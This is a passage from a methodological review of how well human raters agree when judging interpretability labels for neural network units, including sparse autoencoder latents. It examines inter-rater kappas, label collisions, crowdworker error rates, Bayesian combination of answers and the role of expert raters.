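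The team also included only latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, partly because these are easier for people to judge. This is sensible for testing the method, but the ratings do not measure how well the annotators would assess latents with a vague meaning, where raters probably differ most.

### Two researchers on a yes-or-no question

The two researchers rated 40 latents for *From Input to Output*. The interpretations they read were more ambitious than ordinary labels, because each linked the inputs that activate a latent to the effect of amplifying it. For example, if a latent were active on "cat" and "kitten", and amplifying it made the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely", the interpretation would be that the latent responds to cats and promotes affectionate language. Neither researcher could see the other's ratings or the scores a language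 model had given.

The raters agreed on whether an interpretation passed (a rating of 4 or more) for 37 of the 40 latents (92.5%, kappa = 0.826). On the full five-point scale, their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841, and their ratings were within one point on 37 latents.

The kappa is high partly because the team deliberately balanced the sample, drawing the 40 latents from low, middle and high scores. In the full set of 250 latents, 200 interpretations passed all three automated tests. The 92.5% agreement and the kappa are consistent with one researcher passing 27 of the 40 interpretations and the other 28 (or 12 and 13). If each had passed 90% with the same rate of agreement, kappa would have been 0.58.

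There is also some evidence that the full set is harder to judge. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored the same kind of interpretation across the 250 latents and agreed on 80.4% of the pass decisions. However, the two models may simply differ more than two colleagues do.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, measured agreement on how latents affect a model's writing. They used steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes and looks for changes in the text. For each latent, a language model judge read the results, described the effect and listed the texts that showed it.

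To check these lists, two annotators independently labelled 191 steered texts from 25 latents. For each one, they read the judge's description of the effect, an unsteered text and the steered text, then decided whether the effect was present. They agreed on 93% of the texts (kappa = 0.85). The judge's estimated accuracy against the first annotator's labels was 92%.

This is good evidence that two people can recognise a strong effect once somebody has described it. There are three reasons to expect lower agreement elsewhere:

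- The team steered hard, at twice the latent's peak activation, to make the effects easy to judge.
- The 25 latents came from those that the team had kept because the effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more groups of prompts.
- Both annotators read the same description first, so the exercise did not test whether they would have noticed the same effect by themselves.

The kappa's margin of error is also uncertain. If all 191 texts were independent, it would be about ±0.08. But the texts came from only 25 latents, and an annotator who misunderstands a latent's description will probably make the same mistake on several of its texts. If each latent provided only one independent judgment, the margin would be ±0.21. The true margin is somewhere in between.

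In both studies, two people answered a yes-or-no question about the same proposed meaning. Whether a latent has any meaning at all is a different question, which a rater has to answer without a description to check.

### The same two researchers, choosing between meanings

The two researchers in *From Input to Output* also sorted the 40 latents by how their inputs relate to their effects. They had three options:

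- *Equivalent*: the latent responds to a concept and promotes the same concept.
- *Shift*: the two concepts differ, but there is a recognisable link, as with cats and "cute".
- *Break*: both ends are clear, but nothing coherent connects them.

The 70% agreement (28 of 40 latents) and kappa of 0.576 mentioned earlier come from this task. On the same latents, the same raters agreed noticeably less on the kind of relation than on whether the interpretation was plausible. With 40 latents, the margins are about ±0.2 on both kappas, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

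The two researchers must have used the three labels at different rates. If they had used them at the same rates, they would be expected to match by chance on at least a third of the latents, and 70% agreement would give a kappa of at most 0.55. The reported kappa is 0.576. With 28 matches in 40 latents, that value is possible only if one researcher chose the same label in all 12 disagreements and the other chose the same alternative in 11 of them. For instance, one might have used "Shift" 19 times and the other only 7 times.

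If the published figures are accurate, the two researchers drew the same boundary in different places rather than making scattered mistakes. This kind of disagreement is easier to fix than random error, because they can discuss the boundary and write down a rule.

The researchers' disagreement could also affect the main finding about relations, that 70.7% of the latents with reliable descriptions at both ends were Shift or Break. A language model did that sorting, and the published validation doesn't compare its labels with the researchers'. If the researchers disagreed about which latents were Equivalent, the shares they gave that label would differ by almost 30 percentage points. If they disagreed about whether latents were Shift or Break, the 70.7% would hardly change.

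After filtering, Danilov and colleagues had 529 latents, which they sorted by hand according to how steering changed the text. Tone latents change the register, for example by making the text formal or childlike, and Concept latents introduce a subject such as heavy machinery. Their kappa of 0.85 measures agreement on whether an effect was present in a text. They report no agreement figure for the categories and describe the boundaries between them as interpretive.

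Some of their conclusions can hold despite a lot of disagreement. They counted 5 Tone latents in an early layer of the model and 48 in a middle layer, and a few borderline cases could not produce that increase. From the middle layer to a late one, Tone fell from 48 to 36 and Concept rose from 24 to 42. Part of this change could come from how the team classified ambiguous cases, if those are more common in the late layer. For example, if steering fills a text with grease, noise and tired workers, one person could call this a gritty tone and another could call it the concept of a factory.

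### When do two labels match?

Fixed categories at least make it clear when two raters have given the same answer, which free-text labels don't. Raters in the gated SAE study and in *Jumping Ahead* wrote short explanations with their ratings, so anyone who repeated those studies and gave some of the same latents to several raters would have to decide which explanations match.

Suppose that four people write these labels for the invented latent from earlier: "plural nouns", "plurals", "plural nouns in political text" and "politics". There are six pairs of raters, and the number of pairs that agree depends on the rule:

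| Rule | Matching pairs |
|---|---|
| The labels use the same words | 0 of 6 |
| The labels mean the same thing | 1 of 6 |
| The labels mean the same thing, or one covers the other | 4 of 6 |

Under the most generous rule, "plural nouns in political text" matches both "politics" and "plural nouns", but those two don't match each other. The labels therefore can't be sorted into separate categories, so Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas can't be used. Krippendorff's alpha still works if the researcher gives each pair of labels a distance, such as 0 for the same meaning, 0.5 when one label covers the other, and 1 otherwise. The 0.5 is arbitrary, and a different value would change alpha.

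Whoever decides whether two labels match is also a rater. Someone who expects the labels to agree will probably see more matches, and a language model doing the matching will have its own biases. A careful study would therefore have two people match the labels, without knowing who wrote them, and report how well the matchers agree.

Researchers can compare labels by their predictions instead of their wording. They take a set of new texts, use each label to predict which texts will activate the latent, and count how often the predictions match. The result depends heavily on the choice of texts. Suppose one rater writes "French cooking" and the other "Japanese cooking", and each subject comes up in 5 of 1,000 random texts, with no text about both. The predictions match on 990 texts, or 99%, but on none of the ten texts about either cuisine.

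Researchers can also run the disputed texts through the network to see which label is right, as with the two test sentences for "politics" and "plural nouns".

### Labels too coarse to disagree about

Two people can also write the same label because it is short and common. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) studied how often this could happen, using human labels that the Sparse Feature Circuits project had published for latents from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

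The analysis covers 722 latents, which share 235 distinct labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", appears on 101 of them, and 82.1% of latents have a label that also appears on at least one other latent. (The counts that McCann gives for the two models add up to 747, and removing the one duplicate he mentions doesn't bring them to 722, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one latent from 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits. If N is the number of latents and n is the number that carry a particular label, then the information that remains missing after reading the label is, on average,

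H = sum over labels of (n / N) × log₂ n

For these annotations, H is 2.85 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice between about seven equally likely latents (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). The labels supply the other 6.65 bits, or 70% of the total.

This analysis has only one label per latent, so it doesn't measure agreement, but it does show how a matching label can hide a difference of opinion. The annotators sometimes added notes, and those on latents labelled "plural nouns" include "algebra contexts", "any syntactic position" and "multiple languages". If one rater thought a latent responded to plural nouns in algebra, another thought it responded to plural nouns everywhere, and both wrote "plural nouns", an agreement study would record a perfect match. Of the 70 notes, 39 contain a hedge such as "mostly" or "except", which suggests that the annotators knew their labels were approximate.

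Correcting for chance does not reveal these hidden disagreements. Two people who picked labels at random, at the rates found in these annotations, would choose the same one for only about 3% of latents, so kappa would be almost as high as the raw match rate.

Counting similar annotations as matches makes the problem worse. The annotations also include "plural animate nouns" (nouns for people and animals), "plural inanimate nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural subjects". If a study treated all of these as matches for "plural nouns", one answer would cover 193 latents, or 27% of the set. Raters would then agree more often, but their agreement would be less informative.

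The size of the effect probably depends on which latents are chosen. Many of these annotations concern singular and plural forms, and McCann notes that the Gemma latents cluster in one conceptual region. A random sample from a large dictionary could have more varied labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more than human ones, but did not test this.

A repeated label may also be correct. Networks may represent plural nouns in several layers, and latents in different layers are separate units even if they respond to the same words. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann accepts that some repetition of this sort reflects the model and is not a fault in the labels.

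This matters for the two remedies that McCann proposes. The cheap one divides a label's score by the number of latents that share it, so "plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score even where it is the best possible description. The better one tests whether a label separates a latent from its neighbours:

1. Take the latents whose activity overlaps most with that of the latent in question.
2. For each neighbour, find texts that activate the latent but not the neighbour, and texts that activate the neighbour but not the latent.
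3. Show a judge the label and one text of each kind, and count how often the judge gives the first text the higher probability of activating the latent.

A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. McCann describes the procedure but does not run it. It could also compare two raters' labels for one latent. If "plural nouns" scores 0.5 and "plural nouns in algebra" scores 0.9 against the same neighbours, the second rater has found something the first missed.

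In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that a language model's texts were less likely to activate a latent when the model was given an automated description of the latent along with the examples than when it was given the examples alone. After reading samples, they thought the descriptions were sometimes too general.

### Raters who see the same examples

Two raters may also agree because they see the same incomplete evidence. *From Input to Output* describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B for which Neuronpedia, a public website with pages on individual latents, had 45 activating examples, dominated by the English word "the". The researchers then fed the model almost every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and found 22 that activated the latent. None of these 22, which included "inthe" and the Italian words *nei* and *nella* ("in the"), appeared in the 45 examples.

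The best description was Italian words such as *nel* and *nelle*. In the automated tests, it correctly predicted which texts activated the latent and which similar texts did not.

However many raters read the Neuronpedia examples, they could all have agreed on "the word *the*" simply because of the text in that sample. Giving each rater a different random set of activating examples would be a stricter test. If they still wrote the same label, their agreement would be less likely to be an accident of one sample, although a gap in the whole collection of text would still affect every rater.

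### Comparing groups instead of words

An older study of image networks, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), compared annotators without having to match their words. The researchers used a network that classifies photographs of birds. For each of 12 species, they trained a small extra network to reproduce the original's score from five units instead of 4,096 neurons. They then made 1,502 heat maps from 691 photographs, each showing which part of a photograph had activated an important unit.

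Five annotators sorted the heat maps into groups that made sense to them and could name each group. They could leave maps ungrouped and discard any that looked like noise. Each map came from a single unit, but annotators could group maps from different units together or split one unit's maps between several groups. This made it possible to examine whether a unit corresponds to a single concept, which is hard to do when raters must write one label per unit.

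The design also separates the two kinds of agreement, measuring how far the annotators chose the same maps as meaningful and how far their groupings of maps overlapped. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues reasoned that if the groupings overlapped a lot, researchers could work towards a standard vocabulary of visual concepts, but otherwise explanations might have to be tailored to each person. They report "significant agreement" about what the maps denote, and that a large fraction of the maps had a recognisable concept.

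The Rand index measures how similarly two annotators group maps. It is the share of pairs of maps that both annotators put together or both keep apart. Suppose that two annotators sort six maps. The first makes two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second makes three, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, both annotators put 4 together and both keep 9 apart, so the index is 13/15, or 87%. Group names don't affect the index, so it would be the same if one annotator named the first group "beak" and the other named it "bill".

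The Rand index has the same problem as percent agreement, because annotators place most pairs in different groups when there are many groups. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this in the same way as kappa. The first annotator put 6 pairs together and the second put 4 together, so by chance they would share 6 × 4 / 15 = 1.6 pairs. They actually shared 4. The formula uses the average of 6 and 4, which is 5, as the maximum, so the adjusted index is (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6) = 0.71.

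In this example the two annotators see the same things, but the second one splits them more finely. Someone comparing single labels might have recorded a plain disagreement on map 6. Grouping takes longer, however, because each annotator has to compare many examples with one another. It also does not show whether the groups match what the network computes.

### The reported figures

The table lists what each study measured. The values are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and so do the shares of items that raters accepted. None of the studies reports how well researchers agree on whether an SAE latent has a meaning when they judge the same latents without a proposed description.

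| Study | Raters | Items | Task | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE study (2024) | 5 and 7 | 150 and 192 latents | Is the latent interpretable? | None possible, one rating per latent | – |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) | 5 | 405 ratings from 81 SAEs | Does the latent mostly have one meaning? | None in the results | – |
| Tian and colleagues (2025) | Number not given | 102 texts | Does a new text resemble the examples? | Sensible ratings on real examples; on unrelated texts | 96%; 100% |
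| *From Input to Output* (2026) | 2 | 40 latents | Does the interpretation pass? | Percent agreement; kappa | 92.5%; 0.826 |
| *From Input to Output* (2026) | 2 | 40 latents | How plausible is it, from 1 to 5? | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.841 |
| *From Input to Output* (2026) | 2 | 40 latents | Which of three relations? | Percent agreement; kappa | 70%; 0.576 |
| Danilov and colleagues (2026) | 2 | 191 texts from 25 latents | Is the described effect present? | Percent agreement; kappa | 93%; 0.85 |
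| Danilov and colleagues (2026) | Number not given | 529 latents | Which category of effect? | None reported | – |
| McCann (2026) | One label per latent | 722 latents | Write a label | Latents that share a label (not agreement) | 82.1% |
| Hamidi-Haines and colleagues (2018) | 5 | 1,502 heat maps | Group the maps and name the groups | Overlap between annotators | Described as "significant" |

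## Crowdworkers and other non-specialists compared with researchers

Most of the raters described so far were researchers, and some rated units from their own projects. Researchers are scarce, and a large dictionary can hold more than 100,000 latents, so it would be very useful if people paid a few cents per answer gave the same ratings. Outside raters also have no reason to want the results to look good.

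### What a specialist might add

A specialist can bring knowledge of networks, practice with the task, and a stake in the result. These can pull ratings in different directions.

Someone who knows how networks behave will check whether a unit responds to a position in the input, a punctuation mark or several unrelated things, while someone without that knowledge will probably look for a topic. Subject expertise, such as a doctor's ability to read a scan, is different and matters only for units that respond to content in that subject.

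A person who has rated several hundred latents has probably learned to look at the weaker examples before choosing a label, and has a settled idea of what counts as a "Maybe". Non-specialists can gain this practice fairly quickly, especially with feedback.

Researchers may rate latents generously if high ratings would support their own paper. The same stake may also make them more patient, and they might spend ten minutes on a latent that a paid rater would give up on after one minute. Blind rating protects against favouring one method only if raters can't guess the method from what they are shown.

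When a team compares its own ratings with those of the public, the two groups usually differ in several ways at once, including their knowledge and their stake in the results. If the researchers give higher ratings, they may have found real patterns that others missed, or they may just be lenient. Equal ratings are also hard to interpret, because researchers' knowledge could make them stricter about vague patterns while their stake makes them more generous.

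### Predicting activations without knowing about networks

One laboratory experiment comes close to isolating the effect of knowing about neural networks. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict which of two photographs activates a unit more. Each unit was a feature map in Inception V1, an image network. A feature map holds one filter's activation at every position in the image, and the team averaged these activations to get one number per image.

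On each trial, the participant saw two photographs in the middle of the screen, one from those that activated the unit most and one from those that activated it least. The sides of the screen showed one or nine reference images that activated the unit strongly. Some trials also showed the same number of reference images that activated it very weakly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic pictures that an algorithm had generated to push the unit's activation as high or as low as possible. The participant chose one of the two central photographs and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would be right half the time.

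Ten of the 23 participants were experts, meaning they knew or had worked with this kind of network. The other 13 were lay people, and the team described the task to them more simply as picking the "favorite images" of a "computer program". Each person completed 160 main trials, and the trials covered 80 units in total.

The two groups did not differ significantly (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = 0.44), although the team had expected a difference. An F value below 1 means that the gap between the groups is no larger than the variation among people in the same group would typically produce. Both groups did much better with photographs than with synthetic images. With nine strong and nine weak references, participants were right on 91% of trials with photographs and 72% with synthetic images.

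Both groups had practice trials, saw the right answer after every trial, and did not know the purpose of the study. They therefore differed mainly in what they knew about neural networks, though most of the experts had also seen synthetic images of this kind before.

A non-significant result from 23 people is weak evidence that the groups are equal. Based on the F statistic, if one group was ahead by 1 percentage point in the sample, the 95% interval for the true gap would run from about −1.7 to 3.7 points, where negative values mean the other group was ahead. If it was ahead by 3 points, the interval would run from −5 to 11. The groups would have had to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals in a group vary) for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

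The team also split the experts by how familiar they were with this type of synthetic image. With synthetic references, the more experienced experts did worse in a first experiment with ten people but better in the experiment described here. Some subgroups contained only one person, so both trends are weak evidence.

The task was also easier than rating latents in some ways. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range, and participants never had to put the pattern into words. They got feedback, which many lay participants said helped them learn new strategies. People who label latents usually get no feedback, because nobody knows the right label in advance.

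Borowski and colleagues concluded that future studies may be able to use larger groups of lay people instead of selected experts. They warned that some problems remain when an experiment moves from the laboratory to a crowdsourcing platform. In their study, the first author explained the task to each participant in person.

### Students repeating the researchers' ratings

Unlike predicting activations, judging whether a unit is interpretable has no right answer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had outsiders repeat its researchers' ratings of interpretability. A vision transformer is an image network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

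For each layer, the researchers sampled 640 pages, each showing either an SAE latent or a neuron. They rated every page "Yes" (1), "Maybe" (0.5) or "No" (0) without knowing which it showed. Then 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no specialised knowledge of interpretability followed the same procedure. The team recruited them through an online community and paid them at least the minimum wage for about two hours' work each.

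Both groups rated latents significantly higher than neurons in every layer. The paper plots each group's average scores by layer but does not report how often a student and a researcher gave the same unit the same answer. The plot therefore supports the claim that latents are clearer than neurons on average, whether students or researchers are judging. It is much weaker evidence that students could replace researchers in deciding which latents are clear, or in comparing two kinds of SAE, where the difference may be only a few percentage points.

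The page design probably helped the students. Studies of image networks often show raters only the whole pictures that activate a unit most. The researchers found that this was not enough for early layers, where a latent may be active on a single patch, so they added close-ups of the most active patches. They also gave information about the image classes linked to the latent. The close-ups showed the students when a tiny patch mattered, which an experienced researcher might have guessed without them.

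The students may have had very little time per unit. The researchers separately labelled 6,600 latents, at 200 per layer in three models, which implies 11 layers per model. If the students covered all 640 pages for each of the 11 layers once, each student rated 440 pages in two hours, or one every 16 seconds. That is enough time to recognize a latent that responds to dogs, but probably too little for some latents in the middle layers, such as those that respond to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, which the researchers said took a lot of effort to understand.

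The researchers wrote the 6,600 labels themselves and cross-checked one another's work. The student study is evidence about ratings only, and inexperience is more likely to show when people write labels.

### Crowd ratings of language model latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked raters to describe units in the language model Pythia-70M, then score each unit's interpretability and the complexity of its meaning from 0 to 100. For each unit, raters saw passages that activated it, the tokens on which it was most active, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it.

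The team compared neurons with latents, choosing units in three ways. They picked units at random, took the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a model's subject-verb agreement, and took the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies.

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons, mean score | Latents, mean score |
|---|---|---|
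| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The raters found latents clearer than neurons, as did the researcher who scored units for Bricken and colleagues. However, the mean of 32.6 for random neurons doesn't show how the scores were spread. A third of the neurons could have been perfectly clear and the rest meaningless, or nearly all of them could have seemed faintly meaningful.

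The raters whom Marks and colleagues call crowdworkers were more specialised than that term suggests. The team recruited them through the Slack channel of ARENA, a machine learning training programme for people interested in AI safety. They had no obvious stake in the results, but they probably knew something about neural networks, so their scores are poor evidence of how ordinary paid workers would rate features.

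Even these raters sometimes named the topic of the passages and missed the grammar of the marked words. This mistake matters for the verb agreement task, where the useful latents are mostly grammatical. To continue "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose "does" over "do" because the subject is "athlete", not "managers". Marks and colleagues found latents that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others that detect the start of a phrase that separates the subject from its verb. The top examples for the second kind could be about anything, and a rater who doesn't think about sentence structure might label the latent with a topic that several examples happened to share.

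The scores fit this explanation. Latents that mattered for verb agreement averaged 62.3, and those that mattered for the profession classifier averaged 81.5. The second group probably included many latents for jobs and gender, which most people can name easily. But each average comes from only 30 latents, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared 21 participants with a language model rather than with researchers. The participants' explanations of two latents scored lower than the model's. No researchers explained the same latents, so it is unclear whether the participants scored lower because they lacked experience or because five example images were too few for anyone to find the right description. Two latents are also too few to support a general claim about people and language models.

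### The error rate on Mechanical Turk

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured an error rate for ordinary crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The studies above measure ratings, but none gives such an error rate. Workers saw a label, such as "lizard", and selected the pictures that contained a lizard from a set of 15, a task that requires no knowledge of neural networks.

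The researchers then score the label by the correlation between the workers' answers and the unit's activations across the whole dataset. If the label is good, the unit should be active on pictures that contain the concept and inactive on the others, so a label that is too broad or too narrow scores lower. This avoids the problem with showing only top-activating examples, a practice the same group criticised in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

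To find the error rate, the researchers deliberately chose five neurons with clear concepts from the image network ResNet-50 and labeled them with categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by content. Nine workers judged each of 300 pictures, and 13% of their answers disagreed with ImageNet's categories.

This figure may understate workers' accuracy. ImageNet gives each picture one main category, so a worker who correctly spots a lizard in the background of a picture filed under something else would count as wrong. The figure may also overstate how well workers would do on other concepts, because "lizard" is easy and they would probably make more mistakes with "vanishing point" or a particular species of bird.

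### Why 13% is too many for a rare concept

A 13% error rate is mostly tolerable for a concept that appears in half of all pictures. But most concepts are rare, and for a rare concept, false positives easily outnumber true positives.

If one worker judges 1,000 pictures, 10 of which contain a lizard, and makes mistakes 13% of the time, the worker would on average select 8.7 of the 10 lizard pictures and wrongly select 128.7 of the other 990. Only about 6% of the selected pictures would contain a lizard.

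This does serious damage to the correlation. If a worker's errors do not depend on the unit's activation, then

measured correlation = true correlation × (1 − 2η) × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

Here η is the error rate, p is the share of pictures that contain the concept, and q is the share that the worker selects. With η = 0.13 and p = 0.01, q is 0.137 and the whole factor is 0.21, so a perfect label, with a true correlation of 1, would score 0.21. For a concept in half the pictures, the factor is 0.74 at the same error rate.

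Taking the majority answer from three workers per picture lowers the error rate to 4.6%, but that still produces 46 false selections and 9.5 correct ones. Even a perfect label would score only 0.39.

Labelling every picture is also expensive. At 0.4 cents per answer, three answers for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures cost $600 for a single concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used a sample, favouring pictures on which the unit was strongly active and which probably contained the concept according to SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. A random sample can miss rare concepts, since 90 random pictures have a 40% chance of including no lizard at all. To correct for the uneven selection, they gave a picture that was ten times as likely to enter the sample one tenth of the weight in the average. This method, called importance sampling, needed about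 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach a similar accuracy.

### Combining several answers with Bayes' rule

Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the majority vote with a calculation of how likely the concept is to be present, given all the answers. It starts with a prior, the probability before anyone has looked at the picture. For m workers, of whom k answer "yes", the calculation is

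P(present) = prior × (1 − η)ᵏ ηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [ prior × (1 − η)ᵏ ηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − prior) × ηᵏ (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ ]

The arithmetic is easier with odds. If 1% of pictures contain a lizard, the odds that a picture has one are 1 to 99 before anyone looks at it. A worker says "yes" 87% of the time when a picture has a lizard and 13% of the time when it doesn't, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87 / 0.13 ≈ 6.7, and each "no" divides them by 6.7.

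After one "yes", the odds are 6.7 to 99, a probability of 6%. Two "yes" answers and a "no" give the same odds, because the "no" cancels one "yes". Three "yes" answers give odds of 6.7³ = 300 to 99, a probability of 75%. The table compares this method with the simpler methods, which treat 1 as present and 0 as absent.

| Answers | Average | Majority vote | Bayes' rule, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
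| 1 yes | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 yes | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.67 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 yes | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 50%, the same two "yes" answers and one "no" would give 87%. The researchers tried both a fixed prior of 1% for every picture and concept and a prior set to SigLIP's estimate for each picture.

In the tests, the 1% prior did about as well as a majority vote, while using SigLIP's estimates cut the number of ratings needed about fivefold. The 1% prior probably helped little because importance sampling fills the sample with pictures that are likely to contain the concept, so 1% is far too low for many of the pictures workers see.

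Using SigLIP's estimates also means that the score no longer depends only on human judgments. The researchers limited these estimates to between 0.001 and 0.999. In their main study, two workers judged each picture, which is too few to overrule SigLIP when it is most confident. If SigLIP gives 0.999 and both workers say "no", the combined probability is still 96%. If it gives 0.001 and both say "yes", the combined probability is 4%.

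Using SigLIP to choose the pictures and combine the answers could favour labelling methods that rely on similar models. The main study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks, at a total cost of $720. Linear Explanations came first, and it used SigLIP to produce its labels. But it also came first with the 1% prior, with average correlations of 0.18 and 0.15 on the two networks, so its lead does not depend on SigLIP's role in combining the answers. SigLIP still helped to choose the pictures in both cases.

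### When workers make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that every worker makes mistakes at random and at the same rate on every picture, which is why each of the three "yes" answers multiplies the odds by 6.7. If workers tend to be wrong about the same pictures, the second and third answers add less information than the formula assumes.

Suppose a fifth of the pictures are so blurry or crowded that workers guess, and that they make mistakes on 3.75% of the rest. The average error rate is still 13%. But three "yes" answers now mean only a 23% probability that the concept is present, instead of 75%, because three people guessing will all say "yes" to one in eight of these pictures.

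Hiring more workers would fix this problem, since nine people are very unlikely to guess the same way. It would help much less with shared misconceptions. For example, many people would call a newt a lizard. Suppose that 10% of pictures are misleading in this way, and that workers get 90% of those wrong and 4.4% of the others. The average error rate is again 13%. Three "yes" answers now give a 10% probability that "yes" is correct, and nine out of nine give only 13%. The formula ignores shared misconceptions, so it would give near certainty after nine.

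Oikarinen and colleagues collected nine answers per picture, which would be enough to check the assumption that workers' errors were independent. If they were, most of the nine workers would be wrong on only about 0.3% of pictures, or roughly one of the 300. Finding ten such pictures would be strong evidence that workers tended to make mistakes on the same pictures.

The method reduced errors when the researchers tested it with these real answers, so any shared mistakes were not bad enough to spoil it for five clear concepts. Shared mistakes are a greater risk for labels that sound simple but have a technical meaning, because people are likely to misunderstand them in the same way.

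### Attention checks

A 13% error rate could come from many workers making occasional mistakes or from a few who hardly look at the pictures. If 18% of workers selected pictures at random and everyone else was wrong 5% of the time, the average error rate would be 13%. Removing the careless workers would make the remaining answers much more useful. With a 5% error rate and a 1% prior, three "yes" answers give a probability of 99%, and two "yes" answers and a "no" give 16%.

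Researchers look for careless participants with attention checks, questions that anyone paying attention will get right. Borowski and colleagues included trials where one of the two photographs was a copy of a reference image. Their 23 participants missed 13 of 736 such trials (1.8%), and nobody missed more than two, so the team saw no need to exclude anyone. But these participants had been briefed in person and sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest, so the low error rate is weak evidence of how attentive people working alone at home would be.

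When a concept is rare, a check on workers has to include pictures known to contain it. If the concept appears in 1% of random pictures, a worker who never selects anything will be right about 99% of them, and could score higher on accuracy than a careful worker who sometimes makes mistakes.

Attention checks also cannot detect raters who are careful but look for the wrong thing. The raters who wrote down the topic and missed the grammar could have passed every check. Excluding people who fail a check is still sensible if researchers choose the rule before they see the ratings. Otherwise they might, even unintentionally, set a rule that removes the participants who disagree with them.

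### Labels that workers cannot judge

Even careful crowdworkers may not know what a label means. If the label is "Romanesque arch", many will select every arch, and the label will seem worse than it is. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that crowdworkers might therefore favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require subject knowledge.

The workers' limited knowledge could have affected the main comparison. Two of the five methods used large language models to write longer, more specific descriptions, and these generally scored lower than Linear Explanations, which chose a single concept from a fixed list. The researchers attribute the lower scores mainly to the methods themselves, because those descriptions fit only the strongest activations and varied a lot in quality. Linear Explanations also came first in an automated evaluation that used SigLIP instead of workers. This is some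 evidence that the workers' limited knowledge did not decide the result, although SigLIP may also handle simple labels better. The researchers suggest that comparing descriptions within a specialised field may require recruiting experts in that field.

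## Doctors, pathologists and interpretability specialists as raters

Crowdworkers could not judge many labels in medicine and biology, so some researchers who study models in these fields have used doctors and pathologists as raters, though rarely more than a handful. One team has also compared labels written by interpretability specialists with automated ones.

### What knowledge adds

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, trained SAEs on a language model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The top examples of one latent all concern heart conditions, and several contain "avr", which doctors use for aortic valve replacement. A rater without medical training may not know what the abbreviation means.

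The problem is worse with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a computer stores as a string of letters. *InterPLM* (2024) describes latents in a protein language model that activate on amino acids close together, either along the chain or in space. When the chain folds, letters from opposite ends of the string can end up side by side. Nobody can see this by reading the string, but a biologist can see it in a picture of the folded protein. A labeled latent that activates on a protein with no matching entry in a database may also point to a missing annotation.

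*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a research agenda based on this idea. Experts in a field would question a model, receive explanations in terms they know, and order corrections without learning how the model works internally.

### More categories, more stories

The same knowledge can mislead, because someone who knows more categories has more ways to connect unrelated examples. Suppose that each category a rater knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting five unrelated passages by accident, and that these accidents are independent. For a rater who knows m categories, the chance that at least one fits is

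1 − 0.999ᵐ

This is 10% for 100 categories and 63% for 1,000.

Experts also know which things tend to go together, which makes it easier for them to fit what they see into a category. For example, *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) tells a language model that judges descriptions of tissue to act as an expert pathologist and be generous with clinical associations. The model has to accept "nuclear enlargement" as a match for "nuclear pleomorphism", although pleomorphism means that nuclei vary in size and shape, not that they are large. This may be fine when judging a description of a disease, but it would be a mistake when labelling a latent, which could respond to one of the two and ignore the other.

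On the other hand, an expert knows what is ordinary in their field. A doctor who sees "fluids" in every example from an intensive care unit may disregard it, since most patients there receive fluids, but a lay rater might mistake it for the pattern.

### From the stomach to a collapsed lung

Latent 264 in one of Wu and colleagues' SAEs is a hard case for both arguments. Its top examples concern food, fluids, stomach emptying and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and an automated measure gave them a low score for similarity in meaning. The researchers still count the latent as interpretable because the model predicted the code for acidosis (too much acid in the blood) when they forced the latent to a high activation, and they link acidosis to stomach emptying.

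A doctor could add more links. A collapsed lung can stop the body from clearing carbon dioxide, which makes the blood acidic. Acidosis from diabetes can slow the stomach, and large amounts of saline can make the blood more acidic. These links are medically valid, but a lay rater would probably have seen four unrelated topics and answered "No".

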